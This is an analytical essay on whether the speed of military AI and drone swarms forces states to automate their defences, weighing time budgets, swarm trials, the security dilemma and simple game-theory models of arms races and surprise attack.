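# Second-mover fears in military AI: does machine speed force states to automate their defences?

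## The argument and its terms

Since at least the 1980s, some warships and air-defence batteries have had a mode that finds and shoots down incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it on. Artificial intelligence (AI) could extend that practice to much more of warfare, and many officials and strategists think states will have little choice but to allow this. In May 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" while American machines still only help people to decide, and the Terminators turn out to decide faster, "even if they're bad". Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, includes the question with similar remarks by other Pentagon officials in his slide briefing *Ground Robotics*.

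Work was describing the fear of being the second mover, the side that automates later or acts later in an engagement or a crisis. He did not conclude that the United States should follow its competitors. Two months earlier, as the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat* reported, he had said that his country would not give weapons the authority to kill on their own, though "authoritarian regimes" might find the idea attractive. His model was a suit of armour with a person inside, and according to Breaking Defense's *Iron Man, Not Terminator* (2016), he wanted machines that make humans more powerful while leaving them in control. That preference leaves open what happens if keeping humans in control leads to lost battles.

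### The argument in five steps

The reasoning behind Work's question comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Machines act, and coordinate with one another, faster than people can.
2. In some fights that speed decides the outcome.
3. A rival may use it.
4. A defence that waits for people then fails.
5. So the state must automate its defence.

An equally important corollary is that a defence of this kind looks like an offensive force to the other side, or can become one with little change. In August 2016 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told an Army audience about an Israeli experiment he had watched. A tank detected incoming fire, swung its turret round and aimed its gun at the source, then waited for a soldier to pull the trigger. The equipment that protects the crew already does nearly everything that an attack requires. Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash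 War Robots?* (2016) quotes Kendall as saying, "It would take nothing to automate firing back, nothing."

Premise 1 is the easiest to grant, at least for narrow tasks. Premise 2 is harder. In IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?*, P. W. Singer, who writes about future war, imagines a head-on, high-intensity fight that is over in seconds, too fast for a person to take part. Such fights probably exist, but the premise covers only some fights, while the conclusion covers a state's defence in general. The argument therefore needs these to be fights that a state can neither avoid nor accept losing. Work's "even if they're bad" adds the further condition that speed must be worth more than the errors that come with it. How much more it is worth will differ between shooting at a missile over open sea and shooting at a vehicle in a town.

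The "must" in the conclusion is also stronger than the premises justify. It follows from them that one kind of defence fails, but not that automation is the only other kind or that it works.

### The decision loop and the person's place in it

Writers on this subject usually describe speed with the OODA loop, a decision cycle (observe, orient, decide, act) that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd set out. On a ship under missile attack, the radar detects an object (observe), the crew or a computer works out what it is and where it is heading (orient), a person or a computer chooses whether to shoot and with what (decide), and the ship fires (act). The cycle then restarts as the radar checks whether the missile is still coming. Amir Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, adds that each phase is itself a cycle, with smaller loops inside larger ones, so that a war consists of many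 loops running in parallel.

A side that completes its decision loop faster can act again before its opponent has finished reacting to the last move, so the slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already passed. Military people call this getting inside the enemy's decision cycle, and they have tended to take its value for granted. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an essay by someone who attended four futuristic war games, argues that speed had become an embedded assumption even in those games, where players should have been testing it.

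Whether a person fits into the loop depends partly on the time available. According to an article in Hot Air's *Coming soon to a battlefield* (2019), missiles would fly near the Earth at a mile per second within a decade. A crew that first detects such a missile twenty miles away has twenty seconds for the whole loop. If detection, tracking and the interceptor's flight take fifteen seconds, five remain for a human decision, and fewer if several missiles arrive together. With an hour's warning, the same crew would not have this problem. Premise 4 is therefore true of some defences and false of others, depending largely on the warning time.

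A person can be in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop approves each engagement, as the soldier in the Israeli tank did. A person on the loop supervises the machine, which goes ahead unless the person stops it. A person out of the loop neither approves nor supervises. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive weapons, such as the Aegis system on US warships and the Patriot missile battery on land. His example of a weapon with nobody on the loop, which he treated as a rare case, was the Harpy, an Israeli drone that waits in the air for a radar signal and then attacks the radar.

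The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Harpy meets that definition, and so does a Patriot battery in its automatic mode, even with a crew watching the screen. The policy does not forbid such weapons. Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that the policy requires a human in the loop. Scharre, too, has said that senior officers talk of a human "in the loop" but that the policy does not require one.

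People who define autonomous weapons differently can argue for years without discussing the same thing. In 2019 Work was angry with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban. "The weapon doesn't exist!" he said (Breaking Defense, 2019). He meant a weapon that picks its own targets with no human supervision or direction. But by the Pentagon's own definition, autonomous weapons had been in service for decades.

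Step 5 has the same ambiguity. "Automate the defence" may mean that people move from being in the loop to being on it, which many navies have already accepted for missile defence, or that people leave the loop altogether. Premise 4 supports the milder reading first. INSS's *Decision advantage in cognitive warfare part 2* proposes moving the human from the middle of the decision cycle to a supervisory position above it. How much this differs from removing the human depends on whether the supervisor can intervene usefully. Kendall, by this time secretary of the Air Force, thought not. He said that one may watch what the AI is doing, "but if you try to intervene you are going to ...". If he is right about a given fight, using the supervisor's veto would be ruinous, so being on the loop differs very little from being out of it.

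### Three different fears

Work's question combines a worry about what a rival buys and fields ("go to Terminators") with a separate one about what happens once fighting starts ("faster"). A third worry, about who strikes first in a crisis, is often raised with them. The three play out over different timescales and call for different remedies.

The fear of adopting late concerns a period of years. Kendall said in 2016 that "others are going to do it" and that the United States would have "a fundamental disadvantage" if it did not. He worried less that rivals would have better technology than that they would use it more ruthlessly, since software spreads easily and he expected them to have comparable machines. A Pentagon spokesman added that Kendall had not proposed any change of policy. Scharre, however, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also runs a podcast, that in most tactical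 revolutions getting the technology first mattered less than working out how best to use it. A late adopter may therefore lose something by waiting, but it can also watch others and copy them.

Being slower inside an engagement means completing the decision loop seconds or minutes after the enemy, which can happen even if both sides have owned the machines for years. Premises 1 and 2 describe the fear of this delay, and its strongest form is Husain's claim that an enemy with a much slower loop could not respond at all. The fear applies only to particular kinds of engagement, so a navy that needs an automatic mode against missiles does not, for that reason, need to automate its submarines.

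The fear of being struck first is much older than AI. Scharre explains it with nuclear forces. The United States and Russia have both invested in arsenals that should survive a first strike and retaliate, but a large enough strike would still do great damage, so each has an incentive to launch its missiles on warning, before they are destroyed in their silos. Strategists use the term "crisis instability" for a situation in which each side gains by striking first if it expects war. Leaders may have only minutes to judge whether an alarm is real. Automation can support their judgement rather than replace it, and Scharre sees a legitimate case for using it to speed up detection, which would leave them more time to decide.

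Delay can even be useful. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, did not trust the newly deployed system and could not see why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He checked the ground radars, which had detected nothing, and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Scharre remarks that an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. A state that automates everything to respond faster in engagements could lose this protection in a crisis.

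### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

The idea of a whole war fought at machine speed owes much to John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Husain, who founded the AI company SparkCognition. In 2017 they published "On Hyperwar" in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the article's vignettes of autonomous swarms fighting on land, in the air, at sea, in space and in computer networks. The word "hyperwar" dates at least to the Second World War, when it meant war in several theatres at once (MeriTalk, 2018). Allen and Husain redefined it as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that responses become nearly instantaneous (quoted in American Security Project's *Hyperwar*).

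Their idea involves coordination as well as speed, which is why premise 1 mentions both. Husain wrote in 2021 that if AI ran every phase of the loop, it could also coordinate very many machines at once, and a small, mobile force of drones could outmanoeuvre and outmass a much larger conventional one at the points that mattered. He presents the outcome as settled ("In time, AI will win") and asks why his country is not moving faster to embrace it. He has run a company that develops such systems, so readers may want to discount his certainty.

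Elsa Kania's report for the Washington think tank CNAS (November 2017) found a similar view among some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), who anticipated a "singularity" on the battlefield, after which human cognition can no longer keep pace with decisions and combat. The phrase is weak evidence of what China intends, though American discussions often cite it as such in support of premise 3. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a survey of Chinese writing by the American research organisation CNA, reports that most of these writers expect people to remain in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level, and that many hold to the Maoist teaching that humans are the decisive factor in war. Only a minority disagree. However, the same majority expects people to have only limited control of machines at the tactical level, where seconds count. Scharre thinks that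 large-scale war might take several decades to outrun human control, if it does.

### A defence of the conclusion

Most officials who raise the argument stop short of step 5, but Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras (2024), professors at the US Army War College, do not. In "Beyond Belief", the last of three essays for the college's online journal *War Room*, they argue that the United States should lead in developing "empowered military AI", meaning systems that make lethal decisions independently. They say moral objections have a dismal record of stopping the development of terrible weapons. They expect arms control to govern such systems after they exist, and they want the United States to have them before negotiations begin.

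Hill and Gerras support premise 4 in the preceding essay by comparing the human decision-maker to a worker on a conveyor belt that keeps accelerating. Networks of sensors and autonomous weapons produce more decisions than people can handle. A backlog forms, and each late decision makes the next one more out of date. People then improvise by bundling many recommendations into one approval, accepting what the machine proposes without checking it, or quietly altering its settings. The human is then "on the loop", though everyone still says "in the loop".

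This is a good account of how human control decays, and the evidence is troubling. Israel reportedly used an AI system called Lavender to select bombing targets in Gaza, and one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. But Lavender was choosing targets for an attacker. The officer was not racing an enemy machine, and his superiors could have slowed the pace. The case shows how a high volume of targets erodes judgement, but it does not show that a defence loses if it waits for people to decide.

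For premise 3, they give three reasons why Russia and China will push ahead: shrinking working-age populations, regimes that distrust their own soldiers, and fear of an American lead. The first two would hold even if machines were no faster than people. The third is awkward for their recommendation of American leadership, because it makes that leadership one cause of the rival programmes that are supposed to justify it. Strategists call this pattern the security dilemma.

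Hill and Gerras allow that they could be wrong about the machines. They ask for rigorous testing against the standard "be better than the best", and would accept that AI cannot meet it only after honest attempts had failed, which would probably take decades and hundreds of billions of dollars, possibly trillions. That puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. Someone who put it on the advocates of automation instead could accept every one of Hill and Gerras's premises about speed and still keep people in the loop until the machines had passed the tests.

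## What machine speed and coordination add

Premises 1 and 2 combine several possible advantages of machines over people. A machine may react sooner, it may let one person control many weapons at once, and a group of machines may share what each has detected so that they divide the work sensibly. A defence can need one of these advantages without needing the others, and only reaction time is strictly a matter of speed.

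Sharing information helps even when nobody is in a hurry. Suppose ten missiles are approaching and ten crews each pick a target at random without telling the others. On average, nobody will shoot at three or four of the missiles (10 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5), while two or three crews will shoot at some of the others. Crews with a shared target list would cover all ten, even if they worked slowly. Such a list doesn't require AI. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile has divided up targets within a salvo for more than 20 years. The first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next-highest, and so on.

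Scharre expects much more from coordination. He told 80,000 Hours that 10,000 drones hunting independently are very different from 10,000 working together, which could attack from several directions at once and repair their own communications network. In his view, armies have squads, platoons and companies mainly because no commander can give orders to thousands of people directly, and machines might do without that hierarchy. Nobody has demonstrated such coordination with anywhere near 10,000 drones.

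### A time budget for one missile

A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until the missile comes over the horizon. This happens at a distance of about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar 20 metres up and a missile flying at 5 metres, the distance is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and one flying at 850 metres per second takes about 32.

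The crew cannot spend all of this time deciding. Assume, for illustration, that the radar and its computer need ten seconds to detect the missile and establish its track, that the interceptor averages 600 metres per second, and that it must hit the missile at least 3 km from the ship.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the missile is 3 km away | 82 s | 29 s |
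| Interceptor's flight to that point | 5 s | 5 s |
| Detection and tracking | 10 s | 10 s |
| Left for the decision | 67 s | 14 s |

Sixty-seven seconds is enough for a trained person to look at a screen and approve a shot. Fourteen seconds may be enough for someone who expects an attack and faces only one missile, but a second or third missile would use up that time. Premise 2 holds here because a crew that takes 20 seconds to respond to the fast missile loses the ship.

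The same figures show where quicker decisions stop helping. Suppose the crew wants time for a second shot if the first misses, and needs five seconds to see that it has missed. Against the slow missile, this still leaves 52 seconds for the first decision. Against the fast one, the ship would have to launch the first interceptor before the radar had detected anything, so removing the human would not leave time for a second shot. Putting the radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres would leave time, provided that it can pick out the missile against the sea and pass the track to the ship. The horizon from that height is about 235 km away, and the fast missile takes more than four and a half minutes to cover that distance.

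Dogfights are another common example of superhuman reaction. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has long run simulated dogfights between AI agents and experienced pilots. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* cites Scharre's account of agents that flew simulated F-16s through manoeuvres no human body could withstand. Part of that advantage comes from having nobody in the cockpit, so a remotely piloted aircraft would share it. A dogfight is also a duel against one obvious enemy, and a simulation can give the agent cleaner information than real sensors would. The trials are good evidence for premise 1, at least for this task, but weaker evidence about how often such duels decide a war.

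### A hundred drones in a minute

A large attack can overwhelm a crew even when each attacker is slow. Suppose that 100 drones reach a defended site within 60 seconds and that a person must approve each shot, which takes five seconds. One operator can approve shots at 60 ÷ 5 = 12 drones in that minute, and the other 88 get through. Stopping all 100 would take 100 ÷ 12 = 8.3 operators, rounded up to nine, provided that the drones arrive evenly spaced and no two operators work on the same one. If half the drones came in the first ten seconds, each operator could handle only two in that time, and the site would need 25 operators.

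A warship or an air base could probably find nine operators, so for a raid of this size automation saves staff but is hardly unavoidable. Approvals can also begin before the drones arrive. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes about nine minutes to cover the 28 km of the earlier example, which is long enough for one operator to approve 100 shots one by one, a task that takes 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. The difficulty becomes severe if the radar detects the drones late, or if 1,000 of them arrive within the same minute, which would need 84 operators.

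Approving targets in groups avoids the shortage. If software sorts the 100 drones into ten groups and the operator spends five seconds on each group, one person finishes in 50 seconds. An operator who treats the whole raid as one group can spend 20 seconds on it and have 40 left. But an operator who approves a group judges whether the software has sorted the objects correctly, usually without looking at most of them, rather than whether each object is a hostile drone.

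If each object in a group independently has a 1% chance of being something else, such as a friendly drone or a light aircraft, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a group of 100 has about a 63% chance. The risk would be far lower over empty sea, where nothing else is flying, but near an airport it might be high enough to rule out bundled approvals. Hill and Gerras counted such approvals among the signs that human control was decaying, and they are right about crews that improvise them under pressure. Bundled approvals are easier to justify if commanders have decided beforehand where the crew may use them and against what.

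### How many vehicles one person can handle

An attacker has a similar problem with its own drones. Researchers who study how people work with robots use the term "fan-out" for the number of vehicles that one person can manage, and estimate it like this:

vehicles per operator ≈ neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it. If a drone can search alone for 50 seconds and then needs ten seconds of instruction, the operator can attend to five others while it searches. The fan-out, or number of drones one operator can handle, is therefore 50 ÷ 10 + 1 = 6. One person also flew six drones in a British Army trial, whose lead engineer hoped to reach 12, 30, 40 or more. With ten-second interactions, a fan-out of 40 would require each drone to operate alone for six and a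 half minutes.

The formula overstates fan-out because it assumes that the drones need attention one after another. In an attack, many need it at the same moment. Neglect time also shrinks, because a drone that can cruise unattended for minutes may need a decision every ten seconds near the target. If each decision takes five seconds, the fan-out falls to three.

Ukraine's system for controlling groups of cargo drones automates the easy part of the flight. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on a map and the software plans routes that avoid collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes of each flight. The staggered departures presumably keep those final minutes from coinciding. One battalion doubled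 its deliveries within a month, though the ministry did not say how many drones made up a group.

Giving one order to a whole group raises the number of vehicles one person can control much further, since a single interaction then serves every vehicle. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that a 2007 study predicted nobody could reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy, yet one person can now control 100. Group orders probably explain the difference. Sending 100 vehicles on a mission is a different job from attending to five individually, and the person doing it knows much less about what each vehicle is doing.

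### Trials of swarms

In 2015, according to RUSI, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station, and in late 2016 an F-18 released 100 small drones called Perdix. The 2015 drones had little computing power on board, but Perdix used a new Nvidia chip that eased this constraint. Even so, RUSI describes present systems as one operator controlling many platforms, and groups that react collectively to new situations are still mostly a research aim.

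Most of the 2025 and 2026 trials with published details were reconnaissance exercises with far fewer aircraft than Perdix. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes Australian, British and American soldiers launching up to six drones at a time over Salisbury Plain in England, up from two in earlier exercises. The soldiers chose the areas and the type of mission, and software divided each area among the drones, which scanned it and sent back images. The AI models improved through repeated rounds of identification and confirmation. The three countries' swarms could also exchange data, which the British Army's *Strength in swarms* presents as the experiment's biggest achievement.

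Other trials were of similar size. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, supplied the army with a swarm of eight aircraft, which soldiers flew in eight weeks of experiments. In a 2025 trial announced by the UK government, one operator in a crewed vehicle commanded a drone and two ground vehicles, while software classified possible threats and passed them to the operator. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video of ten quadcopters relaying pictures to operators on the ground. None of these trials tested whether a faster decision wins a fight.

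An American live-fire test came closer. Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026) reports that one soldier supervised three small armed drones as they struck three separate targets simultaneously. The soldier gave general orders but did not fly the drones. Auterion's Nemyx software ran on every drone and organised the attack according to set priorities. Each drone would continue its task if it lost contact with the soldier, so the soldier was on the loop only while the radio worked. Auterion's chief executive says that a military either has the advantage of autonomous swarms or does not, with nothing in between, but a test-range strike by three drones is weak evidence for that claim.

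At Project Flytrap, an exercise in Lithuania in May 2026, American and allied soldiers practised pinning down opposing forces with tens of drones at a time, according to Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026). One person did not necessarily control all the drones. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is developing the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet. The Pentagon announced it in November without giving a number of vehicles.

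The largest recent claim comes from China, where state television in March 2026 showed Atlas, a system in which one operator supposedly controls up to 96 drones. According to Report.az's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026), each launch vehicle carries 48 drones and releases one every three seconds, and in the demonstration the system picked out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets by itself. Each vehicle would therefore launch 20 drones a minute. At five seconds per approval, two defending operators could keep up with the drones from one vehicle, and four could keep up with those from two. The attacker would do better to let the drones circle until they could all arrive together, and this timing makes the hundred-in-a-minute case dangerous.

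SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* notes that nobody has independently verified these claims. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, reports that an article from the manufacturer's research institute warns, in general terms, that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat.

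Defenders have begun to test swarms as well. In September 2026 Lockheed Martin demonstrated a group of drones that forms a barrier in the air and changes its shape as an opposing swarm changes course. The company says the formation kept working when some drones temporarily lost their connection (Mediafax's *Noul război*). So far the company's account is the only evidence of how well the system works. If it performs as advertised, it combines the advantages of machines, because people could hardly steer dozens of interceptors into a moving formation by hand.

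### Swarms in Ukraine

Ukraine has used small swarms in combat since 2024. An officer quoted in a 2025 Wall Street Journal report said his unit had used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer more than a hundred times in the previous year. Most missions involved three drones, some involved as many as eight, and tests had used up to 25. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, which relays the report, explains that each drone would otherwise need its own pilot. The software mainly let the unit do more with fewer people.

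Accounts differ on what those people decide. In The Decoder's account, the operator marks an area, a reconnaissance drone maps a route to the Russian position, and two armed drones coordinate which of them will strike and when. Alex Fink, who runs Swarmer, told AFP in May 2026 that either pilots attack manually or operators select the targets and the drones then attack autonomously (blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026)). The accounts may describe different missions, but the difference matters because, under the Pentagon's definition, a drone that finds its own target inside a marked area is an autonomous weapon system and one that attacks a target chosen by a person is not.

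The scale of swarming is also easy to overestimate. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop Swarmer's software, say in *NATO Drones* that it has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but "supported" need not mean that several drones flew together. Even if every mission was a swarm, that would average about 3,400 a month. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces alone flew about 237,000 missions a month between September and November 2026 (710,564 in total), according to their commander's figures in UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026).

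Ukrainian officials claim less than the company does. In May 2026 the head of the defence ministry's AI centre said that swarms were "in the test phase", and the deputy commander-in-chief said that projects were not yet large-scale. In 2025 Firstpost reported RUSI's Robert Tollast as saying that this was not a full swarm in the strictest sense, though he considered even limited coordination a milestone. The head of another Ukrainian drone company told AFP that swarms were "completely overrated". He expects autonomy to matter far more than swarming if a country can apply it to weapons on a massive scale.

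There is some evidence that coordination also helps defences respond quickly. A Ukrainian national guardsman told The Straits Times that the Pasika system had stopped massed Russian assaults that might have been too quick for individual drones. Its drones fly themselves to an area and circle there until the operator, who has identified the targets, tells them to strike. The drones were already overhead, so the defence was fast even though a person chose the targets.

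Russia has mostly relied on mass. Its raids with hundreds of Shahed attack drones look like swarms, but Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) finds no public evidence that the drones redistribute targets or reorganise after losses. They generally follow assigned routes. Such raids can still overload a defence, so a defender may face the hundred-drone problem even if the attacker has no machine coordination. Better coordination would probably make the raids harder to stop. RUSI cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones, and blames a lack of software for planning them.

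Russia's V2U drones coordinate in a crude way that can spread errors from one drone to the next. Each drone has wings of a different colour and a place in a queue of targets. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the first one's target. But a drone that loses sight of its predecessor may jump the queue and lead the drones behind it to do the same. Drones that followed separate routes would not have this fault.

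### Where speed stops deciding

*A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) quotes Sun Tzu's claim that speed is the essence of war to explain why militaries want autonomy. But faster decisions help a force only while decision speed is what limits it, and often a shortage of something else limits it first.

The simplest case is a shortage of munitions, which faster decisions can't fix. A battery with 60 interceptors that never miss will stop 60 of 100 drones, whether it takes a second or a minute to choose them. According to RUSI, dozens of drones would quickly exhaust Arena, a Russian system that shoots down projectiles approaching a tank, even if it can acquire new targets rapidly after each volley. Russia exploits the same weakness in Ukraine by mixing armed drones with decoys that carry no warheads, so that defenders waste ammunition on them. If 40 of the 100 drones are decoys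 and the battery can identify them, its 60 interceptors are enough. Firing at everything immediately would only empty the launchers sooner, so a better sensor would help this battery more than a faster computer.

Poor information limits the attacker as well. Fink and Westlake, who have a commercial interest in promoting autonomy, write that it cannot make up for unreliable intelligence and may "accelerate the consequences". Once drones enter contested airspace and begin to lose contact, the attacker may have little chance to correct a mistake about the target's location. A side that checks its information for an hour before launching could therefore do better than one that launches at once.

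Drone operations depend on a lot of slow human work. The Straits Times reports that even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it. RUSI lists drivers, engineers and specialists in communications and bomb assembly among those who support each operator in Ukraine. Software that replaces pilots leaves most of these jobs in place. In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones hidden deep inside Russia. The drones had some automatic functions but did not act as a swarm. Militarnyi attributes the result to target selection, deception, timing and 18 months of preparation. Russia had time to react during those months but did not know that an attack was coming.

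Some of the delay that people blame on human reflexes comes from the chain of command. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in the PLA's newspaper consider drone warfare too fast for China's chain of command. They point to Delta, which Ukrainian units use to share a picture of the battlefield. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves. An army in this position could save minutes by letting its captains decide, which would take a political change but no autonomous weapons. It matters a lot for premise 4 whether a defence is waiting for its operator or for a general three levels up.

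Speed helps even less in achieving political aims. A swarm may destroy an enemy's drones in an afternoon, but the enemy's government still has to decide whether to give in, and it may build more drones instead. Scharre asked on the 80,000 Hours podcast how anyone would end a war that machines fight at superhuman speed. He expects that people will still have to suffer and die before leaders accept that a war is over.

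### Judgement and the opening minutes

Some critics go further and argue that states are wrong to seek speed, because deterrence depends on judgement. To deter an opponent, a state has to understand the other side's view and make its threats believable. Ved Shinde argues in the Lowy Institute article that machines cannot pull back from war or grasp the consequences of their actions. He draws on Michael Horowitz's thought experiment about the Cuban missile crisis, in which the American ships blockading Cuba are autonomous and programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that crosses the line. If the Soviets had known this, they would have been responsible for starting a war by crossing, and might have been deterred more firmly. But they might also have thought the claim was a bluff, and Washington would have had trouble proving it was true. A technical fault could then have started the war that the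 blockade was meant to avoid.

Scharre adds that people can act on vague orders. A commander can tell a captain to defend the ship but not to start a war, and trust the captain to work out what that means when a strange vessel approaches. Scharre doubts that an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way.

Supporters of automation can reply that a defence has to survive the opening minutes of an attack before anyone can exercise judgement. If the fast missile in the earlier example hits the ship after 32 seconds, the captain's understanding of the Soviet position no longer matters.

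I think this reply is right about the missile, but it covers less than its supporters need. Shooting down a missile that is about to hit the ship is a narrow decision, and commanders can settle most of it in advance. Surviving the first minutes doesn't usually depend on firing on a vessel that has crossed a line or attacking the base that launched the missile. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes states that automate such decisions too, programming their "red lines" directly into enormous drone fleets that attack as soon as a rival crosses one. The scenario is invented and is not evidence of how likely such a policy is. But a state would need a further argument to adopt it, since the 14 seconds in the time budget justify only automatic interception. The hardest cases are those in which the opening minutes threaten a state's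 means of retaliation, because waiting to decide could then leave it unable to respond at all.

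## How fear of moving second becomes pressure to build

A government has to decide years in advance whether its defences will be able to act on their own, before it knows whether a war will come or how automated the enemy will be. Two ideas from the early Cold War explain how fear can lead it to build such defences even if neither side wants to attack.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each acquires power to protect itself. This makes the others less safe, so they acquire power as well, and the first state then has more reason to be afraid than it had at the start. The British historian Herbert Butterfield described the same problem in 1951 and put more weight on psychology. A government knows that it means no harm and finds its neighbour's alarm hard to understand, but the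 neighbour can't be sure of that government's intentions.

Suppose that countries A and B both have coastal missile batteries in which a person approves each shot. A worries about a saturation attack (more missiles at once than its crews can handle) and lets its batteries fire by themselves. B's planners notice that their missiles may no longer get through, and that similar software could direct A's attack drones. They cannot be sure that A will stop at its batteries, so they automate too, and go a little further than A has, to be safe. A now faces a faster rival and takes this as proof that it was right to automate.

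In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) calls Work's question about Terminators a classic security dilemma. He also reports the political scientist Charles Glaser's objection that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter the rival from attacking. The harm comes from how the rival responds. If the rival could not respond, a state might be right to automate. Robert Jervis, who wrote the best-known modern account of the dilemma, argued that it is milder where states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

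Competition can also leave both sides worse off by changing how they fight. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared what France was developing. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much.

The security dilemma models the fear of adopting late, because it works through budgets and procurement and needs no crisis.

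### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling studied a much quicker process in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In his example, a householder takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he expects the householder to think so. Schelling analysed this as a "multiplier" in which each side's fear adds to the other's and makes an attack more likely.

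Some invented numbers illustrate the multiplier. In a crisis, A expects to lose 100 if B strikes first, 40 if A strikes first, and nothing if neither strikes. A therefore does better to strike if it thinks B is more than 40% likely to strike.

1. A thinks there is a 20% chance that B has already decided to attack. This is below 40%, so A waits.
2. A then considers the other 80%, in which B does not want a war. B may still be afraid of A, and A thinks there is a 30% chance that this fear will make B strike.
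3. The total probability of an attack is 20% + (80% × 30%) = 44%, so A strikes first.

B can reason in the same way about A, so they may start a war that neither wanted. But the 30% in step 2 is only an assumption. Schelling tried to find out whether such fears could arise in a model of two rational players who both understood their predicament.

Machine speed could lower the level of suspicion at which a state strikes. If a fast attack could destroy most of A's forces before A's leaders reacted, the loss from being struck first might rise from 100 to 250. A would then strike if it thought an attack more than 16% likely (40 ÷ 250), so its original suspicion of 20% would be enough. Forces that can survive an attack raise the level of suspicion needed. If they cut the loss to 50, A should wait unless it is at least 80% sure that B will attack.

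Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a nuclear version of the fear of being struck first. Leaders may fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then plan to launch on warning, or pre-delegate, which means authorizing a subordinate or a system in advance to act under stated conditions. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system had a similar purpose. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it.

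Neither model covers the remaining fear, which is of being slower inside an engagement. A crew with 14 seconds to decide is short of time even if it knows what the enemy intends. But how badly that crew would perform matters in both models, because it helps determine how much a state loses by adopting late or being struck first.

### Restrain or automate

A simple game shows when the fear of adopting late should change a state's decision. Two states each choose either restraint, where people approve every shot, or automation. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

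| | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Automate | 2 | 1 |

The numbers are illustrative. Mutual restraint is best because both states avoid the expense and the accidents, and restraining alone is worst.

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 3p on average, and automation is worth 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p. Restraint is at least as good if 3p ≥ 1 + p, so p must be at least 50%. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Two states that trust each other enough will both restrain and get 3. Otherwise, both will automate and get 1, and neither can then do better by changing course alone.

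If a state that shows restraint alone may lose a war, that outcome could be worth −4 instead of 0. Restraint then has an expected value of 3p − 4(1 − p) = 7p − 4, which is at least the 1 + p from automating only if p ≥ 5/6, or about 83%. The state still likes mutual restraint best, and its estimate of p may not have changed, but a 20% chance that the rival will automate is now enough to make it automate too.

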